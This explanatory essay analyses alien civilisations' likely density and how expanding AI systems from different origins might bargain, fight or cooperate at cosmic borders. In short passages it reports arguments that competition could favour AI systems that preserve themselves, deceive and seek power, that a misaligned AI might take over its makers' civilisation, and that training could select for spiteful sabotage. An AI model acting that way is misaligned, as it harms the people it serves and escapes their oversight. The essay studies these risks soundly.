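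Finnveden combines the self-indication assumption with the Fermi paradox. Let *f* be the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce a civilisation able to spread between galaxies. He calculates that such civilisations could have reached us by now from about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets, a number we can call *N*. The chance that none did is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−*Nf*). The number of civilisations like ours grows in proportion to how easily life and intelligence arise, which adds a factor of *f*. The weight on each order of magnitude of *f* is therefore roughly proportional to:

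*f* × e^(−*Nf*)

This is largest when *f* is 1/*N*, or about 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's simulation gives almost the same peak, and a median of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At the median, there was about an even chance that nobody would have reached us by now, so our empty sky would not be surprising. The self-indication assumption favours civilisations being as common as possible, and although the empty sky limits how common they can be, that limit is high enough for Earth to have neighbours.

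In Finnveden's simulation, civilisations spread at 80 per cent of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth are the first to arrive in only 5 per cent of the space they can reach. If Earth never expanded, other civilisations would eventually take 64 per cent of that 5 per cent, and the rest would stay empty. The 64 per cent figure varies between about 50 and 80 per cent when Finnveden changes his assumptions about planets and travel. These results depend on travel between galaxies being possible.

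Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain quantities, including how long planets can stay habitable, and accounted for the universe's accelerating expansion. He ran it from three sets of starting beliefs about how easily intelligent life evolves. In the middle set, there is about an even chance that civilisations like ours arise less than once, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. The table shows the resulting chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no expanding civilisations.

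| Starting beliefs about life | Self-indication | Self-sampling among civilisations that have not expanded | Self-sampling among all observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Under 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle | Under 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic | Under 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption with the smaller reference class, yet they reach the opposite conclusion from the one in that column. The conclusions differ because our early date has another possible explanation. Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are so dim that a planet must orbit very close to stay warm. One side of it may then always face the star, and flares may strip or sterilise the surface. If such planets cannot support advanced life, most of the expected latecomers will never exist, and our date is ordinary even without a deadline. Cook's starting beliefs allow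 for this possibility, and the self-sampling assumption strongly favours it.

Hanson and colleagues had considered this explanation and found it too narrow, because it assumes that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. For example, many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would matter little. Cook agrees that much depends on the answer, because anyone certain that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life should expect expanding civilisations in our future even under the self-sampling assumption. However, the result shifts only gradually. When he assumes that the longest-lived habitable planets last at least 30 billion years, and otherwise spreads his starting beliefs evenly, he still finds a 59 per cent chance that we are alone.

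He also argues that the 2021 paper changes its reference class partway through. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years, but they argue that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If there were many hard steps, it would be very surprising for a civilisation in that larger group to find itself on a short-lived planet like ours. Using the larger group therefore favours a single hard step, in which case we no longer seem very early. This criticism weakens the case for a deadline, but it doesn't affect people who accept the self-indication assumption, since they don't need us to be typical.

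Both assumptions have problems. The self-indication assumption can make us nearly certain about distant galaxies that nobody has observed. A reader's comment on Finnveden's post adds that this assumption does not penalise theories tailored to Earth. It gives the theory that life was certain to arise on Earth and exists nowhere else twice the weight of the theory that every planet has an even chance of life. The self-sampling assumption depends on a choice of reference class, and there seems to be no way to determine which class is right. The date when our civilisation appeared is not particularly unusual among civilisations around Sun-like stars, and it is perfectly typical among civilisations exactly like ours.

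The self-indication assumption also favours worlds in which few civilisations ever expand, because expanding civilisations prevent others like ours from arising. In the world that best fits Cook's evidence, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, but only 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours become one of them. An AI system from Earth would have many expanding civilisations to meet, but Earth's civilisation would probably never expand. If it did, its territory would almost certainly include at least 100,000 galaxies.

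Cook prefers to ask how we should act rather than which assumption is true. He uses Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that its copies elsewhere will make the same choice. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should then act as if other expanding civilisations almost certainly exist, because more copies would be acting in those worlds, while someone who wants to maximise average welfare should usually act as if we are alone. But if civilisations that met would probably fight until one held everything, someone maximising total welfare would have less to gain in worlds with other expanding civilisations. A high enough chance of such wars would make it better for them to act as if we are alone.

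### Doubts about the premises

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) disputes the assumption that civilisations are common enough to have neighbours. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each factor, such as the share of planets where life begins. This hides how little anyone knows about some of the factors. Suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets and two equally likely possibilities: life begins on all of them, or it has a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of beginning on each. The average number of planets with life is then 5 × 10¹⁹, but there is still about a 50% chance that no planet has life.

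Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace the best guesses with ranges that reflect the uncertainty. Their range for the number of times life is likely to begin on a suitable planet has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives a large probability of little or no alien life, even with optimistic estimates from the literature, and the absence of any sign of aliens increases it further. The philosopher William MacAskill later suggested that someone could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling the space we would otherwise settle at 90 per cent. In a 2023 reply quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025), Ord still thought we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.

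Sandberg, Drexler and Ord disagree with Finnveden mostly about anthropic reasoning. Finnveden counts our own existence as evidence that life is common, and they do not. This leaves him almost certain that we have neighbours, although he starts from an even lower estimate than theirs of how often life arises, with a median of one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets.

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the idea that evolution on Earth had passed at least some hard steps. Mills and colleagues published one in 2025, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet first had to change, for example by building up oxygen, and each change made the next stage of evolution possible.

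If they are right, the argument from how early we appeared loses its basis, because long-lived planets would no longer have such a large advantage. Civilisations would tend to appear once their planets had reached a certain age, and we would have less reason to think that most are still to come. But if nothing on the way to intelligence is very unlikely, civilisations should be common, and we need another explanation for why we see no sign of them, perhaps that few ever expand.

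Astronomers look for large civilisations nearby by searching for engineering on the scale of galaxies. A civilisation that used most of its galaxy's starlight would give off waste heat that infrared telescopes could detect. Cook cites a 2015 survey by Griffith and colleagues, which examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. The survey does not rule out civilisations that use less. It is also only weak evidence against the 2021 model, which predicts that fast expanders are hard to observe while they are expanding.

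The assumption that expansion is visible may be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that loud civilisations spanning whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could still be expanding quietly. On this view, the 2021 model still limits how densely advanced civilisations can be spread through space, but seeing no sign of expansion is only weak evidence that none is happening. The paper mentions Davies and Wagner's proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts, and finding one would be decisive.

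Hanson and colleagues allow for a milder version of this, in which occupied regions look only slightly different and astronomers have missed their circular edges. They would then lose their evidence about how fast civilisations expand, and civilisations could be slower and closer together. But Hanson and colleagues still assume we would notice if we were inside such a region. If quiet machines could already be here without our knowing, we could no longer infer from our date when the space around us had to be empty, and an AI system leaving Earth might meet its first neighbour almost immediately.

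### Space that others would take

Riché (2025) uses Cook's and Finnveden's results to estimate how much of the space humanity could have occupied would go to other civilisations if humanity never expanded. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, part of his series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, puts the share at about 84 per cent, which he estimated by measuring areas on one of Cook's charts. Finnveden's more conservative model gives 64 per cent.

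These percentages are guides to action, not the chance that neighbours exist. They assume that an agent cares about total welfare and counts the effects of its exact copies' choices along with its own. Such an agent gives more weight to universes that contain more of its copies, where other civilisations are also common. A causal agent that ignores its copies gives most weight to the emptiest universes, because Earth could take the most space there. Riché finds the hypothesis mostly incorrect for that agent. Other civilisations would take at most about half of humanity's share on Cook's starting beliefs, and about 1 per cent on Finnveden's.

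Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should still mostly act on the higher figures. Treutlein mentions the same kind of wager in favour of ECL, and the same objections apply to both.

Earth should remain habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and expand instead. That possibility would raise Riché's main estimate. However, stars would keep burning out until another civilisation arrived. Riché guesses that this would waste about 6 per cent of the resources, which would lower the estimate from 84 to 79 per cent.

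The same figures are also relevant to how often Earth's AI systems would have to deal with other civilisations. If those civilisations would have taken most of Earth's share in its absence, they are already on their way to it, or will be, and an AI system that got there first would still meet them at its borders. How much losing that space to them would matter depends on what they would do with it.

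## How a meeting could lead to war or to a settlement

Unlike agents without contact, two AI systems that met at a border could talk to each other, but they could also fight. They would have no shared history, and much of what each knew about the other would be very old. Suppose their civilisations began a billion light-years apart and met halfway. Ignoring the expansion of space, each border system would see the other's home as it had been 500 million years earlier. A report to its own home would take 500 million years, and orders would take as long to come back. The border systems would therefore have to decide for themselves, or follow instructions their founders wrote without knowing whom the systems would meet.

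These delays follow from the speed of light, but what kind of civilisation we would meet is less certain. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, because he expects AI on Earth to become superintelligent and spread through the galaxy, and sees no reason to think that Earth is special. This argument generalises from one planet, where most of this has yet to happen.

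Whether the two sides would be equally strong depends on whether technology has limits. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that two young civilisations would almost never be at the same level, because technology develops much faster than intelligent life evolves. But he assumes that civilisations eventually reach a point where they can't make themselves much harder to attack. If he is right, two civilisations that had been expanding for hundreds of millions of years could both have reached it.

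Systems that meet at a border might not understand each other at first. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) questions whether we could translate a radio message from aliens at all. The systems would have an easier task, since both could refer to the same nearby stars, but one might still mistake a warning for a threat.

### Dividing a contested region

Suppose the two sides, A and B, both want a border region worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75, and B the rest, is better than war for both. The range is 30 units wide because the two sides would together lose 30 by fighting.

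Now suppose B wrongly thinks that A's chance of winning is only 0.2. B expects 65 from war and A still expects 45, so the least that each will accept adds up to 110, and no deal is acceptable to both. In this example, over-optimism rules out a deal once the two estimates of A's chance differ by more than 0.3, which is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting, divided by the value of the region. War is therefore harder to avoid when the sides would lose little by fighting compared with what the region is worth. If each would lose only 1, a difference of more than 0.02 would be enough to rule out a deal.

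War can also start when the sides agree about the odds but one doesn't know how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B would lose 15, in which case B will let A have up to 75, and a 30 per cent chance that B would lose only 5, in which case B will let A have up to 65. If A asks for 65, it is sure to get it. If it asks for 75, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting it and a 30 per cent chance of a war worth 45, an average of 66. A therefore does slightly better on average by asking for 75 and risking war. If B says it would lose only 5, A has no reason to believe it, because B would say so in either case.

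Honest disclosure would solve both problems, but it may be too dangerous. Perhaps A has a good chance of winning because it has a hidden base. If it revealed the base to correct B's mistake, B could target the base and cut A's chance from 0.6 to 0.4. War would then be worth 25 to A and 45 to B. If they settled and shared the savings from peace equally, A would get 40. A expects 45 from fighting with the base still hidden, so it keeps the secret and fights.

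*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) studies agents that can disclose private information only if certain conditions are met. Here, A could choose to reveal the base only if B had already committed to accept a 60 to 40 division once it saw proof. This requires each agent to inspect the other's workings well enough to know what it has committed to, which current AI systems cannot do.

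Unlike a single fact about a base, a civilisation's willingness to fight may be too complex to disclose or verify, as Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argued in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). A system might hand over a copy of itself for inspection, but the copy could be a fake, and even a genuine one would reveal little about the forces 500 million light-years behind it. In the example, though, the two sides only need to bring their estimates of A's chance within 0.3 of each other.

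*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same kind of bargaining model to war between humans and AI. According to the paper, information failures are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse information differently. All three problems could also arise between two AI systems of separate origin.

It also predicts that changes in relative power would cause trouble, because AI systems would keep improving. Suppose both sides agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.95 once reinforcements arrive. B can expect 25 from fighting now. If B waits, A will accept no less than 80, which leaves B at most 20. B therefore attacks now unless A can commit to a more generous division. Any rise of more than 0.3 would have the same effect. Two civilisations at the limits of technology would have less reason to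 fear a sudden breakthrough. But the contested region might strengthen whoever held it, so that a small concession led to larger ones.

Commitments made before contact could cause a war even if neither side is mistaken about strength. A's founders might have built border systems that never accept less than 70, and B's founders might have built ones that never accept less than 40. These demands also add up to 110. If the border systems cannot change their instructions, they will fight, because getting new ones from home would take at least a billion years. The founders could have left the systems free to compromise, but a neighbour that knew this could demand more.

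### Attack, defence and scorched earth

The losses from a war and the chance of winning it both depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In Wiblin's interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that this balance changes with distance. In Earth's orbit, lasers, missiles and debris can easily reach everything. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, and its target can move in the meantime. Better interstellar travel would make each solar system easier to attack, but a war across a galaxy might again take too long to set up. At the largest distances, the expansion of the universe keeps enemies from reaching each other. Sandberg considers much of this unclear, and expansion does not protect neighbours that have already met.

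Very fast attackers would leave defenders almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) discusses vessels so close to light speed that after a year's journey they arrive only 0.15 seconds behind their own light. The paper describes this as a strong motive for civilisations to hide, or to destroy possible rivals in advance. However, if such a vessel can accelerate at no more than 10 metres per second squared, it can move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in that year. A space habitat that changed its velocity by 2 metres per second just after the launch would be more than 60,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, so a single vessel could not hit it. But a planet couldn't dodge this way, and an attacker could send many vessels.

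In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) argues the opposite, that no defence will be good enough at the limits of technology. People took thousands of years to build today's countries, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Comparable weapons in space might be self-replicating probes that destroy every civilisation they find, or vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at light speed and tear all matter apart. JordanStone guesses there is an even chance that vacuum decay is possible.

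In almost any border conflict, a side that released vacuum decay would eventually destroy itself as well as its enemy. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem because the expansion of space would stop it from reaching everything, but light leaving today can still reach so many galaxies that the "local" region would include both sides of the border. More generally, being able to destroy a region doesn't enable an attacker to take it, and an attacker that wants the region gains nothing by destroying it.

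In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg lists several things that could prevent wars in space: flat borders between sides with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies. He doesn't think mutually assured destruction works at large enough scales, perhaps because retaliation would arrive late and reach little of the attacker's territory.

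The shape of a border depends on when each side set out. Suppose two civilisations start from points *a* and *b* at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, and spread at the same speed *v*. Ignoring the expansion of space, they arrive together at every point *x* for which:

|*x* − *a*| − |*x* − *b*| = *v* × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The left-hand side is the difference between the distances from *x* to the two starting points. If both civilisations set out at the same time, the border is a flat plane halfway between them. If the first leaves earlier, the border is closer to the second and curves around it. For example, if their homes are a billion light-years apart, both expand at half the speed of light and the first starts 400 million years earlier, they meet 600 million light-years from the first's home and 400 million from the second's. Because the border curves around the second civilisation, the first could attack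 from several sides, which may be why Sandberg associates flat borders with peace.

Scorched earth widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If the losing side destroys half the contested region before giving it up, war in the original example is worth 0.6 × 50 − 15 = 15 to A and 0.4 × 50 − 15 = 5 to B, so both sides do better with any division that gives A between 15 and 95. Even if both sides were certain of winning, each would expect only 50 − 15 = 35 from war, so they could still reach a deal. In this example, that holds whenever the loser can destroy at least 35 per cent of the region.

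However, a side that has already lost gains nothing from the destruction, so its opponent may not believe the threat unless that side has bound itself beforehand to carry it out. The wider range also leaves more room for incompatible demands. If A insists on 80 and B insists on 40, each demand would leave the other side better off than war, but they can't both be met, and the war that follows ruins half the region. The ability to destroy also gives a side bargaining power. If only B has it, the range runs from 15 to 75, so A can no longer count on getting at least 45.

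### The argument for striking first

The dark forest argument is a case for attacking before any bargaining begins. Its name comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which compares civilisations to hunters in a dark forest who shoot whatever they find. Naudé's premises for the argument are that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions and that any civilisation might suddenly overtake the others in technology. The conclusion is that a civilisation should destroy any other it finds while it still can.

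Naudé presents this as a game, adapted from a 2020 paper by Yasser. Earth can broadcast a signal or keep quiet. Aliens who receive a signal can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth −1 and the aliens a small gain, because they have removed a possible threat, and every other outcome gives both sides 0. The aliens therefore strike, so Earth should keep quiet. But the payoffs guarantee this result, because in this game a strike always works and has no downside for the aliens, and contact has no benefits.

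Korhonen compares a first strike in space with the preventive nuclear war that some American planners proposed in the early 1950s. To escape punishment, an attacker must identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no witnesses willing and able to attack it in turn. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of these, the chance that someone hits back is:

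1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

Korhonen's calculation treats the four conditions as independent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance that at least one is not met is about 34 per cent. These percentages are illustrations rather than estimates. Korhonen also infers from studies of nuclear deterrence that a threat to destroy between 1 and 10 per cent of a human state may be enough to deter it.

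Korhonen gives several reasons to doubt that an attacker could be so confident. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack would then arrive at least 400 years after the victim sent the signals that provoked it, and by that time the victim might have colonies and weapons. An apparently primitive civilisation might also be a decoy set up by an advanced one to identify aggressors. Even a few survivors could be enough for revenge. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, increasing by 1 per cent a year, would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400, but that is still a very short time for a civilisation trying to secure its distant future.

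A first strike would be even harder against a civilisation that already held many galaxies. If an attacker had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100,000 galaxies, its chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 22,000. The dark forest argument is therefore most relevant before a civilisation has spread. At that stage the attacker might be so far ahead that its victim could never retaliate. Korhonen replies that such an attacker would have nothing to fear and so no need to strike. But it might still want to stop a future competitor for territory.

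Mutual fear can still lead to a war that neither side wants. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each side, and a war that both start is worth 4. If only one side attacks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Two sides that trust each other stay at peace, but a side that sees a 50% chance of being attacked expects 6 from attacking and 5 from holding back, so it attacks. Holding back is the better choice only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will too. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis warn that a first contact without a common language could create this kind of situation, known as a Hobbesian trap.

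Jebari and Asker argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more we haven't seen, and that something stops them from attacking each other. If both sides drew this conclusion, each would have reason to expect peace. What stops them may be fear that others would witness an attack, but the argument doesn't settle this.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined 16 treatments of the decision whether to strike and found that ten assume a known list of players. Dam's own model asks when an agent can rely on an answer based only on the neighbour it has found. The agent wants to survive for as many steps of time as possible. It survives each step with probability *a* if nobody attacks it, and looks ahead *n* steps beyond the first. Let *m* be the number of extra steps it can expect from the better course if no unseen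 agent does anything. That course stays better, whatever else the agent believes, only if the probability that an unseen agent acts is no more than:

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

In Dam's example, the neighbour is a known aggressor whose attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, while a strike against it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With *a* at 0.9 and *n* at 2, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 of the three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so *m* is 0.72 and the limit is about 0.445. If the agent looks 200 steps ahead, the limit falls to 0.039.

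A case for striking that assumes nothing about unseen agents therefore fails if there is an even chance that one of them will act. The limit is strict because it allows for every possible belief about them, including that they will help anyone who holds back and attack anyone who strikes. An agent with good evidence about its wider neighbourhood could still have reason to strike. The same limit applies to arguments for cooperating or doing nothing, and Dam does not recommend any of the three. Unseen agents can also make striking safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike attracts a weak attacker, and a stronger one then goes elsewhere because it expects to find less left to destroy.

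A civilisation could also reveal itself only occasionally. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a universe with both friendly and belligerent civilisations. It recommends sending signals at random, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. This frequency could be extremely small, but the paper still supports sending signals because there are so many stars to try.

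### Borders, trade and joint successors

The simplest peaceful outcome is for two expanding civilisations to stop where they meet. The line between them is a focal point, so they could settle on it with very little communication. Each could also check that the other had not crossed it, which would be much easier than verifying promises about what happens deep inside the other's territory. An advantage for defenders would make the border more stable. If A would lose 60 instead of 15 by attacking, it would expect to gain nothing from war and would accept almost any border. But a rule of stopping at the meeting point gives each side a reason to expand as fast as possible beforehand, even if this wastes resources.

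Neighbours at peace could trade. Korhonen argues that even very unequal civilisations would benefit, because each could specialise in whatever it gives up least to produce. Sandberg expects them to trade information or services, in deals that could reach across political boundaries at the speed of light. He expects raw materials to cost more to ship than they are worth. At 80 per cent of light speed, a cargo's energy of motion is about two-thirds of the energy contained in its mass, and slowing it down would take more energy.

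Whoever sends valuable information first may get nothing in return. Two traders could limit this risk by exchanging a little at a time, but if their galaxies were two million light-years apart, each round would take four million years. Trade would still make war less attractive. Suppose peace brings each side 10 from trade on top of its share of the contested region. A will then accept a share worth 35, and B will accept one worth 55 even if it wrongly thinks that A's chance of winning is 0.2. These shares add up to 90, so a deal is now possible.

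The two sides could go further and build a joint successor, an AI system that takes control of the region and serves both their goals. This could be better for both than dividing the territory. Suppose starlight accounts for 90 per cent of the region's value to A, and the planets account for 90 per cent of its value to B. If they divided the territory 60 to 40, A would get 60 per cent of the value it could get from the whole region and B would get 40 per cent. A successor that used all the starlight for A and all the planets for B would give each of them 90 per cent. A treaty might arrange the same split of resources, but the two sides would have to trust each other throughout the region. With a joint successor in charge, neither could easily break the agreement when it became stronger.

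Building such a system raises the problem of verification again, because each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a bias in the design. Both would also have to hand over enough power for the successor to resist them, and agree how much weight to give each side's goals. If B overestimated its strength in war, it could reject a successor for the same reason that it rejected a division of territory. If the border systems had no authority to bind their homes, the successor could not count on the support of both civilisations until news of it had reached the two homes and their answers had returned, which would take at least a billion years.

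## What other civilisations and their AI systems would want

Whether two civilisations could reach a settlement at a border, or compromise without ever meeting, depends on what each wants. Differences in values can help. For example, a joint successor could use the starlight for one side and the planets for the other.

Shared values can also help agents cooperate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses agents that have some private goals and some shared ones. Suppose each of 1,000 agents can spend its resources on something worth 1 to itself alone, or on something worth 0.9 to all of them. If they all spend privately, each gets 1. If they agree to fund the shared goal, each gets 900. But goals that look alike can still clash. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives the example of superintelligences that all want high reward, but each for itself.

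Values also determine which threats can work and how much each side expects to lose by fighting. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, by Buhler, proposes researching what aliens value. It argues that conflict with alien AI systems would be relatively unlikely to cause much suffering if they cared more about suffering than ours did. This doesn't follow if our own system is the more ruthless one, because it could gain leverage over the aliens' systems by threatening to cause suffering.

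Buhler thinks predicting aliens' values is no harder than modelling how civilisations spread, and notes that biologists and psychologists already study how aliens might evolve, but not what moral preferences they might have. A reader replied that a superintelligence would be much better than us at working out what aliens want, so the question has little practical importance now. This argument is weaker for decisions people must make before a superintelligence exists, including which dispositions to give it.

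### Which colonisers spread

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to predict how colonists would behave without knowing their original values. Suppose one probe in 100 survives to found another colony. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 probes will have ten successors. A colony that leaves when it can launch only 100 will have one, but its descendants move on sooner. Because each colony still replaces itself, they can continue this indefinitely and reach empty stars before the colonies that wait longer.

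Hanson's condition for a stable leading edge is therefore:

*N* / *A* = 1

Here *N* is the number of probes a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. If *N* were larger than *A*, some colonists could give up a little growth for speed and overtake the rest. Colonies at the front grow enormously at each stop, then lose almost all of that growth in transit. Colonists at the front eventually value whatever keeps them there, regardless of what their ancestors wanted.

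This result depends on several assumptions. Colonists' values must vary or change, and each colony must be free to act on its own. Ownership of unsettled stars must be unenforceable, so that the first colonists to arrive keep them. The wave must also travel far enough for selection to take effect. Hanson's model leaves out the defence of settled stars against newcomers, so it doesn't predict what would happen when two waves met and neither had unsettled stars left in that direction.

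Selection has a larger effect over more generations. Suppose half of all colonies have values that reduce their number of successors by 1 per cent in each generation. They will still make up almost 49 per cent of colonies after five generations, but only about one in 23,000 after 1,000 generations. Hanson's colonists take short hops. *Space races*, a study of how to settle the universe quickly, objects that a civilisation that sent probes directly to distant galaxies would go through few generations, which leaves less room for selection.

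Coordination could also prevent selection. Hanson (2008) accepts in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of reckless and careful colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. A civilisation that one AI system controlled from the start might have no internal competition.

Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, generalised Hanson's idea. His essay *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues that values which favour expansion should be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources. Selection can operate within a civilisation, as its expansionist members gain influence, and between civilisations, as the most expansionist take more territory. If an AI system fixes a civilisation's values early, only selection between civilisations remains. Buhler expects this to be much weaker than selection within them,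 because there is less variety to select from.

Buhler considers the thesis almost trivially true, but is unsure how strong the effect is. One reason it may be weak is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to take territory first and use it later. Buhler cites a 2012 argument by Carl Shulman, who expected colonists that want to fill space with happy people to expand nearly as well as "locusts" that want only to spread. A reader added that if propulsion is good enough, mildly expansionist civilisations will spread at almost the speed of light, so fanatical ones can't go much faster.

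Concern about suffering might be a larger handicap. Another reader imagined that reaching the limits of technology required running computations that suffer. Civilisations that refused to do so would lose to those that didn't care, or that accepted the suffering to compete. If there were many routes to the same technology, refusing one of them would be much less of a handicap. Nobody knows which is true, so Buhler's further conclusion, that the most powerful civilisations will care little about suffering, is much less certain than his general thesis.

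### Evolved aliens and the AI systems that replace them

Evolution would give aliens values that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and culture would then change those values. A civilisation that expanded into space must have avoided destroying itself. A reader commenting on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* points out that a misaligned AI could undo much of the effect of this history on values. If it took over, its goals might be closer to a random draw from all possible goals than to anything its makers valued.

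Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all alignment failures, in every civilisation, produce AI systems with the same goal. Such systems would have little to fight about unless the goal was selfish, such as each system wanting reward for itself. If failures instead led to many different goals, neighbouring systems would probably want incompatible things.

People also disagree about whether AI systems would have the drives that evolution gave animals. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun arguing that AI systems never went through natural selection and so didn't need to develop a survival instinct. Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition encourages people to give AI systems more autonomy, and systems that preserve themselves, deceive others and seek power are more likely to spread. *Cooperative Evolutionary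 Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also predicts that AI systems will replace old societies because the AI systems are fitter, but argues that evolution favours cooperation.

These positions are partly about different stages. An AI system could begin without a survival instinct and acquire one through competition with other systems, or it could take control before that competition had much effect. In the second case, its training would matter more than its later history.

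### Preferences that make conflict more likely

Even mild spite makes agreement harder. In the earlier dispute over a border region worth 100, A and B both preferred a division to war if it gave A between 45 and 75. Now suppose each side counts every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to itself. An equal division is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to A. B can expect only 25 from war, so war is worth 45 − 12.5 = 32.5 to A, and A would rather fight.

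If each side gives the other's gains a negative weight *s*, the range of divisions that both prefer to war has a width of:

30 × (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*)

With *s* at 0.5, the range shrinks from 30 units to 10, and A gets between 55 and 65. A deal then becomes impossible if the two sides disagree about A's chance of winning by more than 0.1, instead of 0.3. With *s* at 1, only one division suits both sides, and above 1 none does.

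Macé and colleagues distinguish a general wish to harm others from spite towards a particular group and from vengefulness, the wish to harm wrongdoers. In humans, the general wish is rare but vengefulness is very common. Vengefulness probably evolved because it deters attacks, but people often take revenge in ways that deter nobody. Many religions even teach that sinners are condemned to eternal torment. An unforgiving AI system could likewise keep punishing an opponent long after the punishment stopped serving any purpose.

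Macé and colleagues also mention appetite for risk. Suppose two equally strong sides contest a region worth 100, and a war would leave 70 for the winner and nothing for the loser. If both sides want as much as possible on average, each values the war at 35 and would accept any division that gives it at least that much. The table below shows how this changes if satisfaction grows more slowly or more quickly than territory.

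| How satisfaction grows with territory | Certain share worth as much as war | Divisions both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| With its square root | 17.5 | Each side gets at least 17.5 |
| In proportion | 35 | Each side gets at least 35 |
| With its square | 49.5 | Almost exactly half each |
| With its cube | 55.6 | None |

Two sides in the last row could still do better by tossing a coin for the undamaged region, but only if the loser honoured the result. Humans are closer to the first row. Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. He suspects that an AI system's goals matter less to its neighbours than how easily those goals can be satisfied and how cooperative the system is.

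### How competition can select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might produce spite. Training could favour spite because it makes an agent's threats more believable, so that others give in. The agent could also learn spite by imitating vengeful humans, or develop it through an accident in how it generalises from its training. Spite could also arise because the training rewards agents for scoring higher than others.

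To see how this last mechanism works, suppose two agents start with 10 points each. Each agent can either work, which adds 2 points to its own score, or sabotage the other, which takes 1 point from its own score and 4 from the other's. Each cell gives the first agent's score, then the second's.

| | Second agent works | Second agent sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 12, 12 | 8, 9 |
| First agent sabotages | 9, 8 | 5, 5 |

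An agent always scores 3 points more by working than by sabotaging, so developers who select for high scores favour working. If they instead keep whichever of the two agents scores higher, sabotage is always the better choice, because it beats an agent that works by 9 to 8 and avoids losing to one that sabotages. This leads both agents to sabotage, and their combined score falls from 24 to 10.

Sabotage gives an agent an advantage over its rival here because the rival loses 4 points, while the saboteur ends up only 3 points worse off than if it had worked instead. The advantage mostly disappears in a large group. If an agent has 99 rivals and can harm only one of them, it gives up 3 points to lower their average score by about 0.04. Selection for spite is therefore strongest when there are few competitors, or when one act can harm many of them.

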